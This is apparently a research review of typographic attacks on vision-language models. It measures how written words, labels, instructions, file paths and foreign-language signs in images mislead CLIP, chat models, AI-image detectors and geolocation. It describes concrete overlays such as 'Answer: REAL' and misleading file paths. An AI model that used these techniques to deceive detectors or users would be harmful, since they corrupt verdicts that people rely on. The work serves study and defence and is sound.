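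Real handwriting may be harder to read than these fonts, in which each letter always has the same shape. But a model may need to read every word and number in a mathematics problem, while a sticky note has only one large word, so losses measured on whole pages of text probably overstate the difficulty of reading a note.

Teker and colleagues got almost identical results for light, normal and bold letters, although they list heavier lettering among the things that make CLIP follow the written word. The letters were so large that even the light ones had strokes several pixels thick. Weight could still matter for small text, where thin strokes may disappear when software shrinks the image.

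Lu and colleagues compared changes in the appearance of a misleading word with changes in what it says. They took 600 images with misleading text, 200 of them from *SCAM*, and altered only the area with the text. Five of the alterations kept the word but changed how it looked. These were blur, lower contrast, a slight rotation, halving the size, and redrawing the word in an italic serif font. Five others removed the word or destroyed or replaced its meaning, for instance by changing "pen" to "object". Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B was:

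| Version of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the misleading text | 57.08% |
| Text with altered appearance | 64.64% |
| Text with altered meaning, or removed | 86.57% |
| Before anyone added the text | 88.92% |

Altering the text's appearance recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, while altering or removing its meaning recovered more than nine tenths. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from what the text says. But the comparison depends on how strong the alterations were. They kept 65% of the original stroke colour in the low-contrast version and rotated the text by only 6 degrees, so most words presumably stayed readable. The average gain of 7.6 points from altering appearance also includes blur and smaller letters, which are more likely than a new font to hide a word, so the effect of the font alone could be smaller.

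### Whether models recognise typefaces

A typeface can change how much a model relies on a word only if the model detects the typeface in some way. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading ≠ Seeing* with a benchmark called FontBench. They rendered 250 short texts in 26 fonts and four scripts, then asked 15 models to identify each text's typeface, size, colour and style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) in separate multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

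Thirteen of the fifteen models named the colour correctly in 89% to 100% of cases. They did much worse on typeface (35% to 81%) and size (32% to 52%), and none exceeded 33.6% on style. Zhou and colleagues found that models answered "regular" for 67% to 80% of the texts, whatever the style. The models generally read the text itself without trouble. The other two models, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V, scored close to 25% on everything, including colour, and may have failed to handle the format.

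Zhou and colleagues attribute most of these failures to training data that rarely describes lettering. After they trained a small open model on 3,000 artificial examples, it improved substantially overall and did better than the best commercial model at recognising text size. It still couldn't reliably recognise bold or italic text, which they suggest is harder because the model has to compare the strokes with how the same typeface normally looks.

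These results make it less likely that a model deliberately gives a word more weight because it is in bold. A typeface could still change the vectors that represent the image, and so influence the answer, even if the model lacks the vocabulary to name it. FontBench also provides little evidence about handwriting, because its Latin fonts are serif, sans-serif, monospaced and display faces. The models could usually tell a serif font from a monospaced one but confused similar fonts such as Arial and Helvetica. Handwriting differs from print more than Arial does from Helvetica, so models may well be able to tell handwriting from print.

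In an earlier font-recognition test described by Zhou and colleagues, models tended to answer with the text's content instead of its font. This is the same kind of mistake as calling a clock a taxi, except that here the model overlooks evidence in the letters themselves.

Models may also misreport text that they can't read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* tested models on images of two superimposed texts, one of them shaded, and they almost never read the shaded one. When the prompt explained that there were two texts, some models began to report a second one, but it was usually wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting 1.09 texts per image to 1.99 without transcribing any shaded text correctly. The models sometimes got a few letters right and filled in the rest with likely ones, but in most cases the second text was unrelated to the real one.

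A model may invent text if the prompt implies that there is some to find. Researchers who use transcription to check whether a model can read a faint or unusual word should therefore compare its reply with the actual word and include some images with no word.

### Handwriting as a sign of who wrote the text

People often infer where a text came from by whether it is handwritten or printed. A handwritten word on a sticky note was probably added by one person, while a printed label on a jar probably comes from the manufacturer. A model that made the same inference might trust one more than the other even if it could read both equally well. No published experiment appears to test this directly.

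Some indirect evidence suggests that models associate handwriting with the way people produce it. *Coding the Visual World* (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate what an image shows. For a page of handwriting, GPT-5's program drew brush strokes that formed convincing but meaningless characters. For a printed page, its program set the actual words in standard fonts. GPT-5 evidently treated the two pages as products of different processes. But this was one example of each, and it does not show that GPT-5 would treat one kind of text as more reliable than the other.

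*SCAM* provides only weak evidence that a model's answer depends on who appears to have written the text. Handwriting misled Gemma 3 12B much more often than print did, probably not because it was easier to read. The model may have taken the handwritten note for a real label and the printed one for an edit, but it may also have responded to the size of the letters or the texture of the paper. A note reading "taxi" beside a clock is also a poor test of whether apparent authorship matters, because neither a person nor a manufacturer would have an obvious reason to label a clock that way.

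A better test would use scenes in which it matters who wrote the text. Suppose an opaque jar has a printed label reading "honey" and a handwritten one reading "salt". The handwritten label is more likely to be right about the contents, because someone has probably reused the jar. If the labels instead gave different company names, the printed one would be better evidence of who made the jar. The experimenter would keep the labels the same size, confirm that the model can transcribe both, and swap the words between them. A model that uses the lettering to infer who wrote each label should favour the handwritten one for the contents and the printed one for the manufacturer, whereas a model influenced only by legibility should favour the same kind of lettering for both questions.

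## What the word says: relatedness and plausibility

In one test from *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the word "DOG" lies across a simple line drawing of a cat, and the model has to name the animal it sees. Six of the seven models answered "dog" in all 50 trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "dog" 38 times and "cat" 12 times when the instruction was in English. The test used only one sparse drawing, and the models might have answered correctly more often with a detailed photograph of a cat.

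The word "dog" also had every advantage that content can give. It is a real word, it names a possible answer, its meaning is close to "cat", and it could plausibly appear in a picture of an animal. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose a photograph shows a lemon on a market stall, and the user asks whether the object is a lemon, a lime or a hammer. Four different labels beside the lemon would separate the properties:

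| Label | Real word | Possible answer | Related to lemons | Plausible on the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nolme" | no | no | no | no |
| "hammer" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "scurvy" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "open" | yes | no | no | yes |

The word "scurvy" is related to lemons because sailors ate them to prevent it, but no trader would put that word on a fruit label. A label reading "lime" would have all four properties. Whether a word is a possible answer also depends on the question, since "hammer" is no longer one if the user asks which fruit the picture shows.

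### Real words and nonsense words

Teker and colleagues tested whether the writing has to be a real word to affect the model's answer. They replaced the colour words in their Stroop images with scrambled ones such as "GRIV" and "BLIR", keeping the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP then chose the ink colour in 389 of 500 images (77.8%), compared with 20.0% when a real colour word conflicted with the ink. In another 49 images, the scrambled word resembled the name of the ink colour, and CLIP chose that colour. In only 28 did it choose the colour the word resembled instead of the ink colour, such as "green" for "GRIV" in red. SigLIP-2 chose the caption naming the ink colour in 67% of the images.

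A word can override the ink colour in CLIP's answer even if it has no meaning. Scrambling "GREEN" doesn't show whether meaning matters, because the scrambled letters also no longer match any of the ten captions that CLIP can choose from. Teker and colleagues separated the two properties by printing the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and adding "zarp" to the captions. CLIP chose "zarp" every time.

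A meaningless word can therefore determine CLIP's choice if one of the captions contains the same letters. Teker and colleagues conclude that CLIP matches the text in the image to the text in the caption, much as text-recognition software would. They tested only one nonsense word and did not repeat the test with models that generate text. The result may not extend to chat models, which might recognise that "zarp" isn't a colour.

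### Words that name a possible answer

An earlier experiment made the same comparison with real words and photographs. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, put each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones. CLIP sorted every picture once into the broad categories and once into the specific ones, so the written word was among the candidates in only one of the two tasks. The table shows how often adding the word changed CLIP's choice:

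| Task | Word was a candidate | Word was not a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a broad category | 92.77% | 28.29% |
| Choose a specific category | 73.97% | 41.24% |

Words that named a candidate changed CLIP's choice about two to three times as often as words that did not. The other words still had a considerable effect, and some of it came from their meaning, because CLIP sometimes switched to a category related to the word. The rest could have come from the presence of red letters in the middle of the picture.

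They also tried captions that each named both the red word on the picture and a candidate for what the picture showed. With these captions, specific words changed the choice of a specific category in 34.92% of cases, down from 73.97%. That is almost the same as the 35.33% for broad words, which were not candidates in that task. When every caption names the written word, the word seems to have no more influence if it is also one of the possible answers.

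Chat models can also respond to whether a text states an answer. Lee and colleagues compared their overlays of unrelated words with overlays that pointed to the wrong verdict on whether an image was real or AI-generated. On the larger of their two image collections, the attack success rates for the two commercial models were:

| Overlay | GPT-5.4, real called fake | GPT-5.4, fake called real | Claude Sonnet 5, real called fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake called real |
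|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 6.67% | 3.94% | 8.91% | 6.90% |
| Class label | 32.92% | 45.16% | 60.95% | 37.16% |
| Instruction | 32.51% | 57.80% | 35.38% | 40.23% |
| File path | 79.51% | 17.41% | 97.39% | 13.79% |
| Logo | 41.40% | 45.98% | 30.80% | 31.80% |

A one-word label was at least four times as effective as two unrelated words in every column. Labels and instructions were more effective than unrelated words for every model on both image collections, although in a few cases by only a few points. The logos show that text can suggest an answer without stating it, since neither "Getty Images" nor the Gemini logo contains the word "real" or "fake".

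Text that states the right answer can also push a model towards it. Lee and colleagues added text to AI-generated images that Ivy-xDetector had mistaken for real ones. Text supporting the correct verdict fixed 28% of these mistakes when it was written as a file path, 44% as a label and 48% as an instruction, while unrelated words fixed 2%. Wang and colleagues found that models recognised objects about 20 to 24 percentage points less often with a false word or sentence on the picture than with a true one.

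### When a false claim is credible

In Lee and colleagues' test, the only possible verdicts were "real" and "fake", so any overlay containing either word named a possible answer. But a file path with a folder called "fake" changed 97.39% of Claude's correct verdicts on real photographs, while one with a folder called "real" changed only 13.79% of its correct verdicts on AI-generated images.

Part of this gap could come from which images the success rate includes. Claude recognised 97.92% of the real photographs but only 41.76% of the AI-generated images, so it seems to have answered "real" unless it found signs of AI generation. The AI-generated images it recognised were probably those with the clearest signs, so its answers on them would be harder to change with any text. GPT-5.4 had the same tendency, recognising 97.20% of the real photographs and 48.72% of the AI-generated images.

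If that were the whole explanation, every kind of text would work better on real photographs than on fakes. But for GPT-5.4, instructions worked better on fakes. "Answer: REAL" changed 57.80% of its correct "fake" verdicts, while the reverse instruction changed only 32.51% of its correct "real" ones. File paths must therefore work better in one direction at least partly because of their content.

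A likely reason is that the two paths are not equally good evidence. Someone passing off a generated image as a photograph has a reason to label it "real", but few people have a reason to label their own photograph "fake". A folder is also most likely to be called "real" when the collection includes fakes. The sample reply that dismisses the claim of authenticity fits this account, but a few replies can't show how common this reasoning is, and a model's stated reason isn't always the cause of its answer.

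Not every model followed this pattern. On the same image collection, a path containing "real" misled Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++ more often than one containing "fake" did. Unrelated words also push both detectors towards "real", which explains some of the difference. On the second collection, Ivy-xDetector was misled more often by the "fake" path, while the two commercial models kept their strong asymmetry.

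Reasoning before answering usually increased the influence of misleading text. Lee and colleagues ran three models with and without a reasoning step, and the misleading text succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. For Qwen3.8, a label reading "fake" changed 42.39% of the correct verdicts on real photographs without reasoning and 87.07% with it. The rate for unrelated words rose much less, from 15.82% to 24.61%. In the published examples, the overlay appears in the reasoning as evidence for the verdict. Reasoning about what a text means can lead a model to accept an implausible claim as well as to reject one.

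### Similar classes and invented reasons

Most early experiments chose the misleading word at random. In early 2024, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues compared random words with related ones in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*. They used photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, and put the text in white margins so that it covered none of the photograph. Even the random word was another class from the same dataset, such as the wrong breed for a photograph of a dog. They compared it with the class most similar to the correct one, and with a wrong class followed by a reason to believe it.

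| Text added | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT4-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 27.7% |
| Random class | 66.0% | 27.3% | 26.8% | 25.6% |
| Similar class, chosen with CLIP | 38.9% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Class and reason, written by GPT-4V | 31.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% |

The similarity of the class mattered most for GPT-4V, the strongest of the four models. A random class lowered its accuracy by 6.7 points and a similar class by 33.8. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP lost 23.5 and 33.4 points with a random class, and each lost fewer than 10 more points with a similar one. None of the text affected MiniGPT4-v2 much, probably because the model reads poorly.

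Each photograph had the same list of answers in every condition, including the clean one, so the similar class was always available as a wrong answer. Any confusion between the two classes therefore lowered the clean score too. The conditions differed in which of the wrong answers also appeared as text in the picture.

Even so, the result has two possible explanations. GPT-4V may give plausible words more weight, or it may give every word the same weight and change its answer only when the picture leaves the answer uncertain. A photograph of a Volkswagen contains less evidence against "Audi" than against "McLaren", so the same weight could be enough to change the answer to "Audi" but not to "McLaren".

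The invented reasons test plausibility better. For one old-fashioned-looking car, the added text claimed that Audi was reviving an old design for the modern era, which would explain why the car's look didn't seem to match the label. Qraitem and colleagues then kept the wrong class and changed only the reason. For GPT-4V, a reason written for a different image lowered accuracy by about as much as the class name alone, while one written for the image being shown lowered it further. The longer text therefore made GPT-4V more likely to accept the label only when the reason fit the image.

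By contrast, a reason from the wrong image misled the three weaker models more than the class name did, though still less than the right reason did. These models may have responded partly to the amount of text, or to the confident wording of a sentence they did not check against the picture.

GPT-4V is an old model, and later research makes both findings harder to generalise. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), by many of the same researchers, searched large collections of captioned images for other details that models associate with a class. It found that text could mislead models without spelling out the target class, for instance if it only shared some letters with the class name or sounded similar. Symbols without any text could also mislead them. The researchers selected these details because models responded to them, so the results show that text doesn't have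 to name the answer to mislead a model, but not that arbitrary text usually works as well.

### Choosing words by their similarity to the image

In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson measured relatedness as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the clean image and its vector for each candidate word. They assigned each of 579 one-word class names to a different one of 579 photographs, and repeated the test on five sets of photographs. The encoder had correctly classified every photograph without added text.

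Giving each photograph the most similar word still available raised the attack success rate by 21% compared with random assignment. Wang, Zhao and Larson don't specify whether this means 21 percentage points or a relative increase. If random words had succeeded on 50% of the images, the success rate with similar words would be 71% under the first reading and 60.5% under the second.

They also tested InstructBLIP, using words chosen by CLIP and offering the true class and the written word as the two answers. Its error rate was 51% with random words and 61% with similar ones, a rise of 10 points, or about 20% in relative terms. This doesn't settle what the CLIP figure means, because the two tests differed in their answer options and lettering.

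The words varied widely in strength. Some class names changed the prediction to their own class for fewer than 5% of images, and others did so for more than 20%. Assigning the strongest words to the images CLIP was most confident about did hardly better than chance, so the fit between word and picture mattered more than the word's overall strength.

But CLIP classifies an image by the same kind of similarity that the researchers used to choose the word. The most similar wrong word therefore tends to be the name of CLIP's second-place answer, which needs only a little extra support to win. The word need not be related in meaning to the object in the image. The method matched a dragonfly with "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and a baseball with "ballplayer", but it also matched a pizza with "sidewinder", a snake.

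This may explain why Lemesle and colleagues found no effect of relatedness in CLIP. They used a separate program, trained only on text, to measure how close the written word was in meaning to CLIP's original choice. The words that changed CLIP's choice were no closer in meaning than the words that didn't, and similarity in spelling made no difference either. A program trained on text would hardly place "pizza" near "sidewinder", so the two studies measured different things. Closeness in CLIP's own vectors, which only partly follows ordinary meaning, may be what helps a word mislead CLIP.

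The InstructBLIP result is less circular, because the model was about equally accurate on the clean images whether the wrong option was random (62%) or similar (63%). The similar option was evidently no harder to rule out by itself, but writing it on the image lowered accuracy by 24 points, compared with 13 for a random word. The test is limited by InstructBLIP's low accuracy on the clean images, since guessing between two options would score 50%.

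### Related words and human picture naming

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people for decades. In the picture–word interference task, a person names a picture as quickly as possible while ignoring a word printed over it. As *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* describes, people name the picture fastest when the word is its name, and they are slower when the word is from the same category than when it is a neutral string such as "XXXXX".

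Related words also slow people down more than unrelated ones. *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming* (Fuhrmeister and Bürki, 2021) combined 54 data sets from 22 experiments and divided each person's responses into fifths by speed. The extra delay from a related word was 6 milliseconds in the fastest fifth and 48 in the slowest. Since even the fastest responses showed a delay, the effect doesn't seem to come only from occasional trials in which people choose the wrong word and then correct themselves.

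How strongly the word and picture are related seems to matter much less. Hutson and Damian (2014), in *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*, repeated two experiments that had produced opposite results on this question. They found interference in both repeats, but it was about the same for weakly and strongly related pairs.

The comparison with models is limited because the human effect is mainly a delay, while the model experiments measure wrong answers. A person who takes 48 milliseconds longer usually still names the picture correctly. However, in *Do Cross-Language Script Differences Enable Bilinguals to Function Selectively*, related words made Spanish–English bilinguals name pictures less accurately as well as more slowly.

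Psychologists disagree about what causes the delay. One view is that the picture and the word activate related meanings that compete with each other. Another is that the delay arises later, when the person has to reject the word as a response. The second view is closer to the idea that a written word misleads a model because it is a possible answer.

### Compatible, unrelated and conflicting signs

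*SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of different texts in the same scene. Models have to say where a photograph was taken. The study started with 5,111 photographs containing text, about a third from photo collections on the web and the rest from Google and Baidu street views. Each photograph has four edited versions. The first removes up to three pieces of text, such as a street sign or a shop name. The other three replace the same text with something compatible with the location, something unrelated, or the name of a real place on another continent.

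Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the replacements and an image editor painted them into the scene. People who checked 120 of the edited images could read the new text fully in 105 and partly in the other 15, and found little damage to the surroundings. Twenty models from seven companies then estimated coordinates for every version without writing out any reasoning.

Location has an advantage over a list of categories as a way to measure influence, because a wrong answer can be slightly or very wrong, and its direction is informative. The main measure is the error, which is the distance between the model's estimate and the true location. Li and colleagues compare it with the error on the version without the text:

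change in error = error with the new text − error with the text removed

A positive result means that the new text made the estimate worse. They also convert each error into an accuracy score:

score = e^(−0.005 × error in kilometres)

The score is 1 for a perfect estimate. It falls to 0.5 at an error of just under 140 kilometres and to less than 0.01 at 1,000 kilometres, so an estimate in the wrong country scores almost the same as one on the wrong continent.

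In one street view, the researchers replaced a sign reading "Lonsdale St" with "Rue de Rivoli", the name of a street in Paris. With the sign blank, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed a location 41 kilometres from the correct one. With the new name, its guess was 16,771 kilometres off and within 15 kilometres of the Rue de Rivoli, and its score fell from 0.81 to almost zero.

The averages over all models, with the score as a percentage, were:

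| Text in the photograph | Change in error | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | – | 37.7% |
| Compatible | −379 km | 44.4% |
| Unrelated | +959 km | 30.7% |
| Conflicting | +1,577 km | 29.9% |

Compatible text helped and the other two kinds hurt, so the models were responding to the text's content, not just its presence. Some of the benefit may come from information missing from the original scene. Gemini usually had the true location when it wrote the compatible text, so it could have chosen a name that was easier to locate than the one it replaced.

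Unrelated text lowered the score almost as much as the name of a distant place, and for five of the twenty models the drop was slightly larger. This may not hold for all irrelevant text, because Gemini was instructed to write the unrelated text in a different language or script, which is itself a strong clue to location. The +959 kilometres therefore combine the effects of irrelevant content and a foreign language or script. Unrelated text in the local language would have been a better control.

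Conflicting names stand out more clearly in the average error because they send the estimate further away. To check whether estimates moved to the false place or just became less accurate, Li and colleagues looked up the coordinates of the injected names and found usable ones for 1,732 photographs. Depending on the model, between 6.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 20.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the estimates were within 50 kilometres of the false place. The published percentages for each collection are consistent with samples of only 160 to 188 photographs, so small differences between models may not mean much.

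A further measure records how much closer the estimate moved:

movement = distance from the false place with the text removed − distance with the conflicting text

On average, every model's estimates moved towards the falsely named place, by 343 to 1,926 kilometres depending on the model, but the median movement was often close to zero. It was 0.00 kilometres for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 1 for GPT-5. Across the models, 44.5% to 60.6% of estimates moved closer to the named place at all, roughly what small random changes would produce. For the models with medians near zero, most false names therefore had little effect on where they placed the photograph, but some moved the estimate to another continent. A few models were affected more consistently, such as Grok 4, whose median was 725 kilometres.

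The false names misled models much more often in some photographs than in others. GPT-5.4 guessed a location near the false place for 35.1% of the pictures in one web collection, but only 3.3% of the Google street views. Street views usually show roads, buildings and vegetation, which can rule out the wrong continent. Photographs from the web may show less of the surroundings, so a false name could have more influence. Low accuracy alone doesn't make a model vulnerable, since most models were least accurate on the Baidu street views yet seldom followed the false names there. They may have easily recognised the country as China, but not the city.

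Models also often failed to notice the conflict. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the text with the rest of the scene, it identified only 14.2% of the conflicts. A prompt meant to alert it to conflicts raised this to 49.0%, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 38.3% to 37.3%. With the same change of prompt, GPT-4o mini noticed a smaller share of the conflicts but its accuracy improved. Noticing that a sign doesn't fit the scene and ignoring it when answering seem to be separate abilities.

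*SIGNPOST-BENCH* does not show whether plausible false text is more persuasive, because the compatible text was plausible but broadly true, and the conflicting text always named a place on another continent. Isolating plausibility would require comparing two false names at similar distances from the true location, where only one fits the language and architecture of the scene.

### Possible answers and persuasive ones

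For CLIP, a written word's influence depends mostly on whether it is a possible answer. CLIP chose the nonsense word "zarp" every time once it was on the list of answers, and real words had much less influence when they were not on the list. Similar words also seem to have more influence on CLIP largely because they were already close to being chosen.

Many tests of chat models give the written word the same advantage by offering it as an answer option. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this can hide considerable differences between words, since having GPT-4o plan the text made a considerable difference to LLaVA-1.5 only when the questions were open. Nearly any relevant word is a possible answer to an open question, so the choice of word can matter more.

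Among words that name a possible answer, the more capable chat models seem to be influenced more by plausible ones than by implausible ones. The evidence is that GPT-4V was unaffected by reasons that didn't fit the picture, and that file paths containing "fake" were much more successful with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Neither result depends on adding a new answer to the list. But the strength of the visual evidence may explain part of the difference in both cases, and the file paths come from a task in which a claim about an image's origin is unusually relevant.

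An experiment with the lemon on the market stall could separate the two factors by comparing the labels "lime" and "hammer", once with both words among the answer options and once with neither. If it matters whether a label is a possible answer, both labels should lose most of their influence when they are not among the options. If plausibility also matters, "lime" should mislead the model more often than "hammer" when both are options. The fruit in the photographs would have to be unmistakably a lemon, because otherwise the model might answer "lime" out of uncertainty about the picture.

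## Language and script

Nearly all the writing in the experiments described so far was in English, and so were the questions. A sign in another language can differ from an English one in its script (the characters), its language (the vocabulary) and whether its language matches that of the question. Suppose a photograph shows a clock and a user asks in English what it shows. Five notes beside the clock could all mean "hammer":

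| Note | Language | Script |
|---|---|---|
| hammer | English | Latin |
| martillo | Spanish | Latin |
| mangchi | Korean | Latin |
| 망치 | Korean | Hangul |
| 해머 | Korean, borrowed from English | Hangul |

Replacing "hammer" with "martillo" changes the language but not the script, and replacing "mangchi" with "망치" changes only the script. Replacing "hammer" with "망치" changes both. If the user asks in Korean instead of English, the word that matches the question's language is "망치" rather than "hammer".

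The language and script of text in an image could affect the answer in separate ways. A model that reads Hangul poorly may not recognize a Korean word. A model that correctly reads the Spanish word "martillo" on a picture of a clock still has to connect it with "hammer" before "hammer" can compete with "clock" as the English answer. A foreign sign may also be evidence of where a photograph was taken, even if the model can't understand it.

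No published experiment appears to have compared notes like these on photographs of objects. *SCAM* used only English words, which Westerhoff and colleagues name as a limitation. The evidence therefore comes from related tasks.

### Which scripts models can read

A word's meaning can influence a model only as far as the model can read the script. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models transcribed sentences in 158 scripts, rendered on a plain white background. It counted a transcription as nearly perfect if errors amounted to no more than 5% of the characters. The table shows the share of nearly perfect transcriptions for three general-purpose models. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 replied in the right script, regardless of accuracy.

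| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, right script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95.3% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 99.7% |
| Korean (Hangul) | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Japanese | 98% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Chinese | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic | 88.8% | 79.0% | 69.8% | 98.8% |
| Arabic | 58.8% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 99.8% |
| Thai | 68% | 31% | 51% | 100% |
| Georgian | 89% | 17% | 8% | 96% |
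| Khmer | 28% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three models read Korean at least as well as they read the Latin alphabet, so writing a clear word in Hangul should not by itself make it illegible to them. Arabic and Thai are harder, and two of the models transcribed no Khmer sentence nearly perfectly. The scores are for whole sentences, so they probably understate how often a model can read one large word on a sign, but photographs can make reading harder. The best six models all did worse when Kargaran and colleagues made the images look like worn, badly scanned documents.

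GPT-4.1 recognised Khmer script every time but could not transcribe the sentences. The meaning of a Khmer sign may therefore have little influence on the model's answer, but the script may still suggest that the photograph comes from Cambodia.

Models that can't read a script seldom return an empty reply. Averaged over all scripts and models, 68.4% of the replies were in a different script from the one in the image, and 6.0% were empty. Gujarati text, for example, sometimes came out in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A sign that the model can't read could therefore add a word to its reasoning that isn't in the image.

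### Translated overlays

Lee and colleagues seem to have run the only controlled translation test with conflicting text. They translated their English overlays into Korean, Chinese and Spanish and tested them on the same two specialised detectors and 200 images they had used to compare text sizes.

After translation, class labels and instructions made real photographs seem fake much less often. But instructions and file paths kept much of their power to make fakes seem real in all three languages.

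The results for English text help to interpret this difference. In the main experiment, which used more images, the average success rates for the two detectors were:

| English overlay | Real called fake | Fake called real |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Class label | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Instruction | 25.1% | 78.0% |
| File path | 19.9% | 53.7% |

Even unrelated words push these detectors towards "real", so a translated overlay that meant nothing to them might still succeed on about 23% of the fakes, but on only about 1% of the real photographs. Because some of the remaining success on fakes could come from the mere presence of writing, the sharp fall on real photographs is the clearer sign that translation weakened the influence of the text's meaning.

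Translation also leaves parts of some overlays unchanged. A file path keeps its slashes and ".png" ending in any language. In Spanish, the label "REAL" can stay the same, while "FAKE" becomes "FALSO", so a Spanish overlay pointing to "real" may be nearly identical to the English one. This similarity could explain some of the success on fakes in Spanish, but not in Korean or Chinese.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss on real photographs to translation in general and don't single out the two languages with a different script. If the loss was about as large for Spanish overlays as for Korean ones, unfamiliar characters can't be the main cause. The detectors may instead have connected foreign words less reliably with the verdict "fake", or they may have interpreted the words correctly but given them less weight. Asking the detectors to transcribe and translate each overlay would have helped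 separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the translation test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5, which may handle foreign words better.

### Misspelled overlays

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of spelling mistakes by replacing letters in their English overlays with neighbouring letters on the keyboard, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Instructions became steadily less effective as the rate rose, while file paths lost comparatively little of their effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that a path remains recognisable by its structure.

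The file paths also received less damage, however. For short overlays such as instructions, the rate was the share of characters to change. For file paths it was the share of words, and only one character changed in each selected word. If the selection was random and independent, the chance that the four-letter word "real" or "fake" stayed intact was:

| Error rate | In an instruction | In a file path |
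|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 30% | 24% | 70% |

At the highest rate, the word that points to the verdict would remain intact in about a quarter of the instructions but in most of the file paths. That could explain much of the difference even if the structure of a path doesn't matter. A fairer test would misspell the same word in the same way in both kinds of overlay.

The decline for instructions suggests that these detectors respond to the particular word and not just to text laid out like an instruction. It doesn't show whether they failed to recognise the misspelled word or recognised it but gave it less weight.

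### The language of the question

Whether a model has trouble connecting text in one language with a question in another can be tested without any conflict between text and picture. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, translated the labels on 128 charts and tables into 23 languages besides English and kept the numbers the same. They asked 25 models about each version, once in the language of the labels and once in English. Averaging the published scores over the 23 languages gives the last column of this table:

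| Model | English labels, English question | Other labels, English question | Other labels, question in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.3% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2% | 54.2% | 64.0% |

All 25 models scored lower when the question was in English and the labels were not. This drop combines the difficulty of the foreign labels with the effect of the language mismatch. The last two columns isolate the mismatch by using the same images and changing only the language of the question and answer. The mismatch lowered Qwen3.5's score by about 10 points and MiniMax-M3's by about 2. It made practically no difference to GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini did slightly better with English questions.

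An English question about foreign labels often requires the model to translate a label for its answer. But compared with English labels, foreign labels lowered scores even when the answer was the same in every language, such as a number, by 3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for MiniMax-M3. Jiang and colleagues produced the first version of the labels with Google Translate, and both of their reviewers were native Chinese speakers, so translation errors may account for some of the losses.

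GPT-6 Astra scored between 77.3% and 85.2% on charts in each of the 23 languages, including those written in Arabic, Thai and Telugu script, when the question was in the same language as the chart. A model like this could probably connect "martillo" or "망치" with "hammer" easily, so the need to translate is unlikely to protect it from a conflicting word. A test with charts can't show whether it would give the foreign word as much weight as an English one, because questions about charts require the model to use the labels, while a question about a clock gives it no reason to use the note.

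Language matters differently for CLIP because it compares images with captions. CLIP chose the nonsense word "zarp" when the same letters were in a caption, so a Spanish note might lose much of its influence if all the captions are in English. The caption's language also matters by itself. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) kept the same image encoder and changed only the caption's language, testing 13 languages. For Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish, the image regions that best matched a caption overlapped less with those for the English caption. Basque and Luxembourgish use the Latin alphabet, which suggests that script alone doesn't explain the lower overlap.

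Training on several languages might also change how an encoder responds to English writing. *SCAM* tested an ordinary and a multilingual version of SigLIP with the same patch size and input resolution. When the photograph contained a handwritten English word, the multilingual version chose the right label 89.66% of the time and the ordinary one 80.96%. The multilingual encoder may learn to rely less on English words in a picture because they are less useful for matching it to captions in many languages. But a CLIP encoder trained with a multilingual text encoder was only about 2 points more accurate than the standard version with the same patch size, so multilingual training doesn't reliably have this effect. All the handwritten words were in English, so *SCAM* didn't test whether multilingual encoders are more easily misled by words in other languages.

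### Interference between languages in people

Experiments with bilingual people suggest that a word's script can reduce its interference even when people can read it. In *Do Cross-Language Script Differences Enable Bilinguals to Function Selectively*, Spanish–English and Japanese–English bilinguals named pictures in English while ignoring a printed word in their first language. Both groups benefited when the word was a translation of the picture's name, so the Japanese speakers evidently processed the Japanese words. But words related in meaning to the picture interfered only with the Spanish speakers. The different script may have helped the Japanese speakers separate the word from the English name they needed, although the two groups also differed in their languages and backgrounds.

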